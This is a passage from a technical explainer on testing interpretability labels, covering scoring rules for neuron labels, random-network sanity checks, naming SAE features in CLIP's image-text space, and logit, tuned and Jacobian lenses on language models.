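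| Scoring rule | Neurons whose score dropped with half the labels missing | Neurons whose score dropped with twice as many labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Fit rate | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Firing rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
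| AUROC, as defined above | 52.8% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. If we remove five of the ten heron photographs from the list, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy falls only to 0.9995, because the neuron and the label still agree on 9,995 photographs. AUROC falls only to 0.99975, because the five herons that now count as negatives are far outnumbered by the 9,990 other negatives, on which the neuron does not fire.

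Oikarinen and colleagues got almost identical results with a less artificial kind of error, in which they replaced the random additions with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog".

They also used neurons whose function they knew to check how well each rule ranks correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores near 0, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and the fit rate 0.67. Cosine similarity did well here despite its poor results in CLIP-Dissect, probably because concept labels are zero for most images and CLIP's raw similarities are not. However, adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations can change its cosine similarity score a lot. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the averages first.

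### Why checking the top images isn't enough

The most common check is to show people the images that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label fits. This measures only the fit rate, so "animal" would get a perfect score for the pet neuron. The crowd ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels have this weakness.

Adding random images to the test set doesn't reliably expose a label that is too broad. A popular shortcut is to take half the test images from the neuron's strongest activations and half at random, then compute a correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues found that with this sampling, doubling the number of images marked as matching the label lowered the score for only 60 percent of neurons. If a label wrongly covers one image in a hundred, a random sample of 25 will usually include none of those images.

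Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use this kind of sampling to score SAE features in vision models. A language model reads captions of image patches and describes what activates a feature, then predicts the feature's activation on patches from five more of its top images and five random ones. For one SAE, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real activations, and −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions. The captions do contain information about the features, but the score could still fail to detect that a label is too broad. The score didn't correlate strongly with any other measure of SAE quality they tried. In a user study, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores, but the study used only 14 images, and the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

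Testing only the firing rate has the opposite problem, because it ignores how often the neuron fires on images that don't match the label. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) uses the same 80 percent threshold as Dalal and colleagues. A neuron labeled "snowy mountain" passed by firing on 95 percent of snowy mountain images, but it also fired on 53 percent of other images. If one photograph in a hundred showed a snowy mountain, fewer than 2 percent of the photographs that activated this neuron would show one.

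A proper test needs people to judge images across the whole range of activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that this costs about $600 for one neuron and one label. They also found that crowd workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". At that error rate, if a concept appears in ten of 10,000 images, one rater per image would produce about 1,300 false positives and nine true positives.

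Their solution is to show raters mostly the images that affect the correlation most, and to weight each answer to correct for the uneven sampling. They then combine the ratings with Bayes' rule. If an image has a 1 percent prior probability of containing the concept, three raters who all see it raise that probability to only about 75 percent, whereas a majority vote would treat it as certain. Together these steps cut the estimated cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720. In that comparison, Linear Explanations produced the best labels overall. It describes a neuron as a weighted mix of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat".

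### Testing labels on generated pictures

*CoSy* introduced a test in 2024 that can check a label without annotated photographs. The test gives the label to an image generator, runs the pictures through the network and compares the neuron's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. The two scores are the AUROC and the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs.

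The test works well on clear cases. For output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, the correct class names averaged an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The researchers then compared labeling methods, including CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and INVERT, on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. INVERT chooses the annotated concept with the highest AUROC. The table shows three of the networks, all trained on ImageNet.

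| Network | MILAN, AUROC | CLIP-Dissect, AUROC | INVERT, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (a transformer trained without labels) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses its labels by the same measure that the test uses. CLIP-Dissect beat it on all the convolutional networks when the measure was the difference in average activation. MILAN may have scored poorly partly because its labels, which include "white areas" and "nothing", are hard to draw. In another test across the layers of a smaller network, all the methods' labels scored worse in early layers.

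Generated pictures can't reveal that a label is too narrow. If we label the pet neuron "dog", every generated dog excites it, and the label looks perfect. Cat photographs in the control set may excite the neuron too, but a few of them barely affect the AUROC. The control set may also contain real dogs, which the test wrongly counts as images without the concept. The generated-picture scores that favored Contrastive Semantic Projection over older methods share this bias toward narrow labels. A remedy from the sanity-test paper by Oikarinen and colleagues is to combine the firing rate on generated pictures and the fit rate on real ones into an F1 score. In the toy example, "dog" would get 0.8, "animal" 0.67 and "pet" 1.

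### When the judge resembles the labeler

A wrong label can also score well when the model that judges it is similar to the one that chose it, as with SigLIP and CLIP in the correlation test by Bouanani and colleagues. SigLIP should catch some of CLIP's mistakes, but if both models associate cartons with cats, "cat" gets a high score for the carton neuron.

Generated pictures reduce this problem because the final score depends on the neuron's own response to each picture, but they don't remove it. *CoSy* chose its image generator and prompt by using CLIP to compare generated pictures with real ones. A generator may also draw a cat for the label "carton", and CLIP might not detect the mismatch.

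Human ratings are more independent, but the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues uses SigLIP to choose which images the raters see. This alone shouldn't bias the result, because the weighting corrects for it, but a poor choice of images makes the estimate noisier. One version of their method also uses SigLIP's prediction as the starting probability in Bayes' rule, so its mistakes can carry over into the final labels. The cleanest check is to test the judge on images people have annotated, with concepts as rare and specific as the labels in question.

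### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Another check is to run the whole procedure on a network that can't have learned the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, in a language model with random weights, some components of the activations correlate significantly, at the usual 5 percent level, with whether a film review is positive.

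*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of networks for tabular data, tests how strongly a neuron favors one of C concepts, using a score s between 0 and 1. If neurons had no real preferences, the probability of a score of at least s would be (1 − s)^(C − 1). With 20 concepts and s = 0.4, this is 0.00006. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has 20,000 pairs of neuron and concept, so we should expect about one score that high by chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes such results.

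Some findings survive this correction but also appear in random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing results with those from the same network after randomizing the weights in all or some of its layers. The random rotations in Network Dissection were an early test of this kind.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared labels for SAE features in trained and random language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. One language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in a text activate the feature. In many settings, labels for random networks scored about as well as labels for trained ones, especially in the larger networks. When the researchers fed the network noise instead of consistent word vectors,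 the scores fell to near chance.

The labels for random networks can still be correct. Features in these networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, and a random network can preserve the difference between "Paris" and "London" without having learned anything about cities. A label like "the word Paris" can therefore correctly describe the inputs that activate a feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the scores didn't reflect this difference.

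Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trained. In another, the directions could move only slightly. These baselines scored an average of 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A good label is therefore weak evidence that training found a meaningful direction.

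The newest comparison of this kind for vision models is more encouraging. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, searched for the SAE features that best matched concepts people had annotated in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Trained SAEs had clearly higher F1 scores than an untrained SAE or random activations, but a popular measure of similarity among the images that activate a feature hardly distinguished the three.

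Even an untrained SAE gets better matches as it grows, because more features give more chances of a lucky fit. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. They also made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast. A feature that matches "spotted breast" should switch on when the spots are added and off when they are removed. Untrained SAEs scored near zero on this test. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, the F1 scores improved up to 2,048 features, even after the subtraction, but the response to the edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches probably came from features that respond to things that tend to appear with the concept in photographs.

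## Naming directions in a shared image-text space

CLIP-Dissect and its successors need images to find out what a neuron responds to. Images seem unnecessary for naming a direction inside CLIP itself, because CLIP puts images and texts in one space, where we can compare the direction with words.

### From a direction to a word

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) introduced a naming method that later work on CLIP has adopted. They trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of about three million web images. Its encoder computes the feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the embedding from the feature directions dᵢ. They then embedded 20,000 common English words and gave each feature the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to dᵢ.

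When only feature i is active, the decoder outputs a multiple of dᵢ. The label is therefore the word that CLIP would assign to an imaginary picture containing only that concept.

Two slightly older methods also describe CLIP's vectors with texts. SpLiCE (2024) writes each image's embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings from a fixed vocabulary, with positive weights, so every component already has a name. TextSpan (2023) describes attention heads, which are parallel components within a transformer layer. It picks the text whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output, removes that direction, and repeats the process on the remainder. Rao and colleagues instead use the SAE to find the directions first and then look for words to name them.

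To test the names, they sorted the features by similarity to their names and sampled from the top, middle and bottom. People looked at the images that most activated each feature and judged whether these shared a recognizable concept and whether the name fit. SAE features generally did better on both questions than CLIP's own neurons named by CLIP-Dissect. Features with low similarity often had no consistent concept. Like other checks on top images, this one can't detect names that are too broad.

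The word list matters here as much as it does for CLIP-Dissect. Rao and colleagues found two features that were labelled "bridge" but responded to different kinds of bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, the features got these more exact labels. When they removed "bridge" instead, the labels became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges. The nearest word may therefore name something associated with the concept rather than the concept itself.

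### The modality gap doesn't change which word wins

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. This separation, called the modality gap, seems like a serious problem for a method that matches image directions with words.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, trace the modality gap to the start of training, when the images form one tight cluster and the texts another. CLIP's training mainly requires each image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, which is possible even if the clusters never meet. Early training steps flatten both clusters along the line that joins them. Later steps align images with captions in the other directions but have almost no effect along this line. Under certain assumptions, Chowers and colleagues prove that the gap becomes a single vector, the same for every image-caption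 pair and at right angles to the differences within each modality.

We can check what such a gap does to labels. Write each text embedding as tⱼ = m + sⱼ, where m is the average text embedding and sⱼ is what distinguishes text j from the average. Text embeddings have length 1, so for a direction d of length 1 the cosine similarity is just the inner product:

d·tⱼ = d·m + d·sⱼ.

The term d·m is the same for every word. It raises or lowers all the scores together, so it can't change which word wins.

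The offset does make the scores hard to interpret. Suppose one direction has d·m = 0.20 and its best word adds 0.08, for a total of 0.28. Another has d·m = 0.05 and its best word adds 0.15, for a total of 0.20. A cutoff of 0.25 would keep the first label and reject the second, even though the second word stands out more from the average text. SemanticLens partly avoids this by subtracting the score of an empty prompt, whose embedding presumably contains much of the same offset. The user study by Rao and colleagues shows that raw similarity can still help rank features within one SAE, but a cutoff chosen for one model has no fixed meaning in another.

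Subtracting m from every text doesn't change their ranking, since it subtracts the same d·m from every score. But the resulting vectors no longer have length 1, and many procedures rescale them so that they do. Each score then becomes d·sⱼ/|sⱼ|, which favors texts close to the average. For example, a word with d·s = 0.12 and |s| = 0.6 ranks above a word with d·s = 0.10 and |s| = 0.4 before rescaling, but below it afterwards, when their scores are 0.20 and 0.25.

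### Words that win too often

Moving the images can change the winner too, as Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show for image classification. This has the same form as naming, with an image x in place of the direction and class names as the candidate labels. A common correction computes the gap vector g, the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. It then moves every image by −αg and every text by +αg. The score of class j becomes

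(x − αg)·(tⱼ + αg) = x·tⱼ + αx·g − αg·tⱼ − α²|g|².

Only one of the new terms, −αg·tⱼ, depends on the class. It comes from moving the image, and it gives class j the same bonus or penalty whatever the image shows. If the gap were exactly perpendicular to the differences between texts, this term would be equal for all classes and cancel out.

In real models the bonus doesn't quite cancel. Sato and colleagues tested CLIP on ten datasets at α = 0.5, which makes the two averages coincide before rescaling. Classes with a larger bonus received more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. Mild correction helped, and at the best setting it fixed 3,487 wrong predictions and made 1,556 correct ones wrong. At the worst setting it made 33,804 correct predictions wrong, and on average two-thirds of these went to the five most common wrong classes in each dataset. When the team subtracted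 the bonus from the scores, predictions became less concentrated on every dataset and accuracy partly recovered on most.

Some embeddings, called hubs, attract too many matches even without a correction. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) describes hubs as embeddings that are close to many unrelated examples and often occur in spaces with many dimensions. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) reports their effect on image search in COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. When one CLIP model chose the wrong photograph for a caption, it chose a hub 41 percent of the time.

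*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) explains how a hub, an item close to many others, can rank above the correct match. In ImageBind, which embeds several kinds of data in one space, images and their own captions have an average similarity of only 0.31. An image moved toward the center of all the text queries reached an average similarity of 0.39 with them, so it was closer to a typical query than most images are to their captions. The reverse case matters for naming, where a text may be close to many images or feature directions. *SPECS* (2025) reports that training a CLIP model to reward detailed captions produced caption embeddings that were overly similar to many images, which made retrieval worse.

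These studies concern retrieval and classification, so they don't measure how often a hub becomes a feature's name. But it could happen if all the feature directions share a component c, so that dᵢ = c + rᵢ, because word j then gets the same bonus c·tⱼ for every feature. CLIP-Dissect penalizes words that suit most neurons, but plain nearest-text naming doesn't. Subtracting each word's average score over all features would remove the bonus, but it would also penalize words that really do describe many features. One word labeling many features with unrelated top images is a warning sign.

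Removing the modality gap is a poor way to reduce hubs. Alomari and colleagues looked for directions along which CLIP's image and text encoders agree more on wrong pairs than on right ones. The two leading directions aligned with the gap and with the average of all embeddings. Removing them made retrieval worse on every CLIP model tested, because they also carry useful content. Shrinking a quarter of all directions by 10 percent, followed by a smaller second round, improved retrieval on all 21 models and reduced the median share of failed image searches that returned hubs from 28 to 19 percent.

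### Features that respond only to images or only to texts

The gap causes more trouble when an SAE turns it into features. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) trained SAEs on image-caption pairs and counted the features that were active on new pairs. Many features responded only to images or only to captions. The table compares ordinary SAEs with the group-sparse version they developed as a remedy. SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 are other models with image and text encoders.

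| Embeddings | Type of SAE | Images only | Texts only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ordinary | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP | group-sparse | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP 2 | ordinary | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP 2 | group-sparse | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2 | ordinary | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| AIMv2 | group-sparse | 185 | 216 | 3,910 | 7,977 |

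About a quarter of the ordinary CLIP features were active only for images. The criterion for the "Both" column is loose, since a feature qualifies if it is active for just one image and one caption, even if the two are unrelated.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from the idea that a concept shared by images and texts should have the same average squared activation in both. They trained SAEs with a small reward for similar activations on an image and its caption. Across six models, the features that responded to both images and texts carried all of the alignment between them. Features that responded to only one fully accounted for the modality gap, and removing them closed the gap without harming performance. An image-only feature may record that a picture has been badly cropped. Captions rarely mention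 this, but the feature still gets the nearest word on the list as its name.

A feature that responds only to images or only to texts can still get a good name. An SAE may learn one feature for dogs in images and another for dogs in texts, with directions similar enough that "dog" is the nearest word to both. This may be why Rao and colleagues got many good names from an SAE trained on images alone.

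The group-sparse SAE discourages such duplicates. If zᵢ and wᵢ are the activations of feature i on an image and on its caption, training adds a penalty proportional to

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²).

If the image activates one feature at strength 1 and the caption activates another at strength 1, the sum is 2. If both activate the same feature at strength 1, the sum is √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower when they share a feature. In the full version, each training step also switches off the same random set of features for the image and the caption, which leaves fewer features that never activate.

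To test how much image and text activations have in common, Kaushik and colleagues classified images by comparing their feature activations with those of the class names. Accuracy rose from 66 percent with the ordinary SAE to 84 percent with the group-sparse one on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from 30 to 37 percent on ImageNet. CLIP's original embeddings reach 92 and 69 percent, so even the group-sparse SAE loses much of the alignment.

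### Golden retrievers and blonde hair

Kaushik and colleagues also used the names to explain a classifier they trained on CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs to detect blonde hair. The classifier is a single direction θ, and an image counts as blonde if its embedding has a large inner product with θ. For each SAE feature they computed dᵢ·θ, then read the names of the seven features with the highest values.

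The ordinary SAE's list began with "beautiful blonde" and "golden retriever" but also contained "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". The group-sparse list contained "blond girl", "blonde woman", "young blonde" and "britney spears", as well as "golden retriever". Its mentions of girls and women point to a known flaw in this dataset, where blonde hair is correlated with being female. The ordinary list would have been little help in finding this flaw.

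Kaushik and colleagues blame bad names for the difference, but the test doesn't establish this. In terms of features, the classifier's score is approximately

θ·x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(dᵢ·θ).

An inactive feature adds nothing to a photograph's score, however large dᵢ·θ is. "Cactus" could be the correct name of a feature that happens to point partly along θ but never activates on faces. Averaging zᵢ(dᵢ·θ) over photographs of blonde people would show which features the classifier's decisions depend on, and the images that activate the "cactus" feature would show whether its name is right.

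### Building shared features into CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) avoid using a separate SAE. They trained a CLIP model from scratch with 72 times as many entries in the final embedding and set negative entries to zero. The model has 55,296 features, of which fewer than 1 percent are active for a typical input. Most features respond to both images and texts, and most already did after 1 percent of the training.

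Qin and colleagues name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and finding which ones activate it most. This is still nearest-text naming, because a feature here is one entry of the embedding, and a word's activation is the inner product of its embedding with the direction that has a 1 in that entry and 0 elsewhere. The difference is that training shaped this direction for images and texts at once.

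One Sparse CLIP model averaged 75.6 percent on six standard classification tests, and an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison averaged 75.1. The sparse model did worse at retrieval, finding the right image for a caption on the first try 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 for the ordinary model. Sparse CLIP's features don't show what existing CLIP models have learned, so the method is only useful to someone willing to train a new model.

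The evidence for the names is also weaker than the evidence for accuracy. Qin and colleagues report that the top words and top images matched for most features, but they show this mainly through examples. One feature responds to images of British money, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities, so the single nearest word would be too narrow a label. Names can also change during training. One feature's name went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham", so researchers need to name the features again for each version of a model.

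### Phrases and the order of words

Single words can't express which property belongs to which object, and longer labels don't necessarily solve this problem. In a test from *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), CLIP had to choose between two captions for each image of two objects, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colors swapped. It chose the right caption 56, 51 and 50 percent of the time on three datasets of artificial scenes, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

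Image and text embeddings both encode which property belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read off the color or other property of a given object and tested them on combinations absent from training. The classifiers were right at least 95 percent of the time for image embeddings and 99 percent for text embeddings. The failure occurs when image embeddings are compared with text embeddings. A linear transformation of the text embeddings, trained on captions with swapped properties, improved the matching.

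A feature direction could represent a red cube beside a blue sphere, yet the label "blue cube and red sphere" could score just as high as the correct one. Labels that name one object, such as "blonde woman", are less prone to this problem.

### When a name from geometry says something about inputs

The nearest word is better evidence of what activates a feature if matching images and texts both activate it. The word's lead over other candidate words should also be larger than the score changes that small differences in wording can cause. In an example from Chowers and colleagues, CLIP correctly classifies a photograph as a dog when the choices begin with "a photo of a", but misclassifies it as a frog when they begin with "photograph of the". Repeating the naming with several such templates is a quick way to find labels that depend on the phrasing.

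Even a stable name describes only the decoder's direction dᵢ, while the encoder, which has separate weights, determines when the feature is active. So dᵢ can point toward "sunglasses" even if the feature misses many pairs of sunglasses or activates on other things. The name also doesn't specify how much of an object must be present to activate the feature. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature labeled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur.

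Photographs can settle these questions. Geometric naming has an advantage over CLIP-Dissect here because it chooses the label without using probe images, so any annotated photographs not used to train the SAE can serve as an independent test.

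## Reading language-model states as vocabulary words

A language model already has a list of candidate labels, the tokens whose vectors make up its unembedding matrix. Methods that label a model's intermediate states with words are called lenses. A lens usually labels a layer's whole state at one position in one text, so the label can change from one word to the next.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. A logit is a token's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities. For a state h,

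lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h)),

where W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The model uses this same formula on its final state. The logit lens uses it on an earlier state, as if the remaining layers did not exist.

This is reasonable when few layers remain. Each layer adds its output to the state, so the final state is

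g = h + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ,

where the u's are the outputs of the k layers still to come. When k is small, h usually makes up most of g, and the two give most tokens similar scores.

In earlier layers, the u's can outweigh h. The logit lens also assumes that every layer represents a concept by the same direction as the final layer. Training doesn't require this, because the model applies W only at the end. Suppose that states have two entries and that the final layer's vectors for "the" and "spider" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A middle layer can store the idea of a spider as (1, 0) if later layers add (−1, 1). The final state is then (0, 1), and the model can produce "spider". But the logit lens labels the middle state "the".

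*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before layer 58, and "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers.

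The logit lens is most accurate in the last few layers, but these are the least interesting layers to label because their states mostly encode the next token, which we can already read from the model's output.

### The tuned lens

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to correct for how directions change between layers. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a vector b so that softmax(W norm(Ah + b)) comes as close as possible to the model's final output probabilities.

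The objection to the tuned lens is that its training rewards a good guess at the output, whatever the state contains. If a state contains "Mars" and the answer will be "red", training favors a map that turns "Mars" into "red". This seems to happen in Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onward and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

Gurnee and colleagues found a more basic problem in the first third of the model, where the trained matrix A did almost nothing and only b made the lens better than the logit lens at predicting the output. b is the same for every state, so a label that depends mainly on b carries little information about the state.

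The tuned lens predicts the output better than the other lenses at every depth, so it works for measuring how early the output becomes predictable. But it is misleading to read its top token as the concept that the layer represents.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, built by Gurnee and colleagues, instead uses the effect of a small change in the state on what the model later produces. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is how much entry i of the final state changes per unit of change in entry j of the earlier state. In the spider example, the later layers turn a state (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₁ + h₂), so the Jacobian has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), the final layer's vector for "spider".

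In a real model the slopes depend on the text, so the method averages them. If hₜ is the state at position t and gₛ is the final state at position s, then

J = average of ∂gₛ/∂hₜ over all positions t, all positions s ≥ t, and all prompts.

The prompts are 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like the model's training data. The result is one matrix for each layer, and the readout is

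lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh)).

When J is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. On Sonnet 4.5, the researchers usually measured the effect on the next-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last sometimes made the readouts noisier.

Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a push toward "spider" may make "8" more likely. In another text, it may make "web" more likely. If the effect that recurs across texts is a higher chance of saying "spider" at some point, that effect remains in the average while the others largely cancel. The average includes later positions because the model may not say the word until later, if at all.

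This is still nearest-text labeling. Apart from the rescaling, the score of token v is wᵥ·(Jh) = (Jᵀwᵥ)·h, where wᵥ is the token's row of W. Each layer therefore has one direction per token, Jᵀwᵥ, and the label is the token whose direction has the highest inner product with the state. The directions come from average effects, but a readout doesn't show that the word affects the text at hand. For example, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts while Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, but swapping the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one left the continuation in Spanish.

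In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's token scores look like random noise, with no small group of tokens standing out. Recognizable concepts appear from about layer 38 to layer 92, after which the lens returns the predicted next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack concepts that a word could name or the lens fails to find them.

### Comparing the three lenses

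The Mars prompt shows how differently the lenses can label the same states.

| Lens | Change to the state before applying W | Source of the map | Top tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | none | no fitting | fragments, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned | Ah + b | trained to match the model's output | "red" from layer 38 on |
| Jacobian | Jh | slopes averaged over 1,000 passages | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

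For a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. They checked how often the concept was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. The logit lens came close on two, including multi-step factual questions, but fell well behind on the others, such as arithmetic and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on two sets where the next token was only a period or a line break.

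The test favors the Jacobian lens in two ways. Every hidden concept had a single-token name, and none was the model's next output, so a lens trained to predict the output was bound to do poorly. When the researchers instead measured how well each lens predicted the next token, the ranking reversed, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the model. We should prefer the Jacobian lens for finding intermediate steps, which is our purpose here.

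The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens may also depend on the task. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3, a large open model, questions such as "What is the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon?", followed by a row of meaningless dots. The logit lens found the two numbers and their sum in the model's states at the dots. A Jacobian lens found each of them most clearly at the same layer and position as the logit lens did, and the two lenses' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other.

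### What a list of tokens leaves out

This kind of lens can return only single tokens. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that the two belong together. A readout also doesn't show how its words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without showing which one the model is counting.

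A readout leaves most of the state unlabeled. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state as a sum of lens directions with positive weights. About 25 directions were typically active in the middle layers, and they never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the states beyond what random directions would. The labeled part may still matter a great deal, because variance doesn't measure importance.

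A word's absence from a readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke its own lines in about the right places, which requires some record of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered correctly.

The words that do appear can be too specific. After the model read a list containing only "shark", the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When it read lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model hadn't yet read. So "whale" can label a state that represents something broader, such as sea animals.

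### Why the average works, and when it fails

The Jacobian lens replaces many layers of nonlinear computation with a single matrix. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is justified. They treat the average of the model's present and future final states as a function f(h) of the current state h. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian is exactly the best linear approximation to f, the one an ordinary least-squares fit would find.

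The one-dimensional case shows why. For a state that is a single number with density p, integration by parts gives

E[f′(h)] = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh.

For a bell curve with mean m and variance σ², the derivative of the density is p′(h) = −(h − m) p(h)/σ². Substituting this gives

E[f′(h)] = E[f(h)(h − m)]/σ² = Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h),

which is the slope of the least-squares line.

If the state doesn't follow a bell curve, the average slope and the slope of the best-fit line can be completely different. Suppose the state is always close to −1 or +1, and the later layers output −1 for anything clearly negative and +1 for anything clearly positive. The output is flat around both values, so the average slope is 0, but the best-fit line has slope 1. Because the average slope is 0, the lens would miss a signal that the later layers use.

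Yan, Ding and colleagues estimated both the error from non-Gaussian states and the error from using a linear map at all on the open model Qwen3-8B. Both errors were larger in layers further from the final one. This suggests that the lens causes at least some of the noise in readouts from early layers, but it doesn't prove that those layers contain concepts to find.

The theorem also treats the later states as a function of one earlier state, although they depend on the rest of the text too. In practice, the averaged Jacobian and a fitted linear map often disagree. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used English text to fit a Jacobian lens and a regression-based lens similar to the tuned lens on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. The two lenses gave different top tokens for 92 percent of 80 prompts at the earliest layer tested and for 49 percent at the latest.

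Yan, Ding and colleagues found that a small share of the pairs of positions accounts for most of the average. Many of these pairs link a position with itself or a close neighbor, which pulls the readout toward words that the model is about to produce. The rest involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest slopes made it better at recovering intermediate concepts.

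In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated much of the original study on open models and found that a lens can fail without any sign. One model, Ouro, passes its state through the same 48 layers four times. A lens fitted to the final output returned only punctuation during the first three passes, while lenses fitted to the end of each pass returned recognizable concepts from the second pass on. Someone using only the first lens could have concluded that the model did nothing of interest before the last pass.

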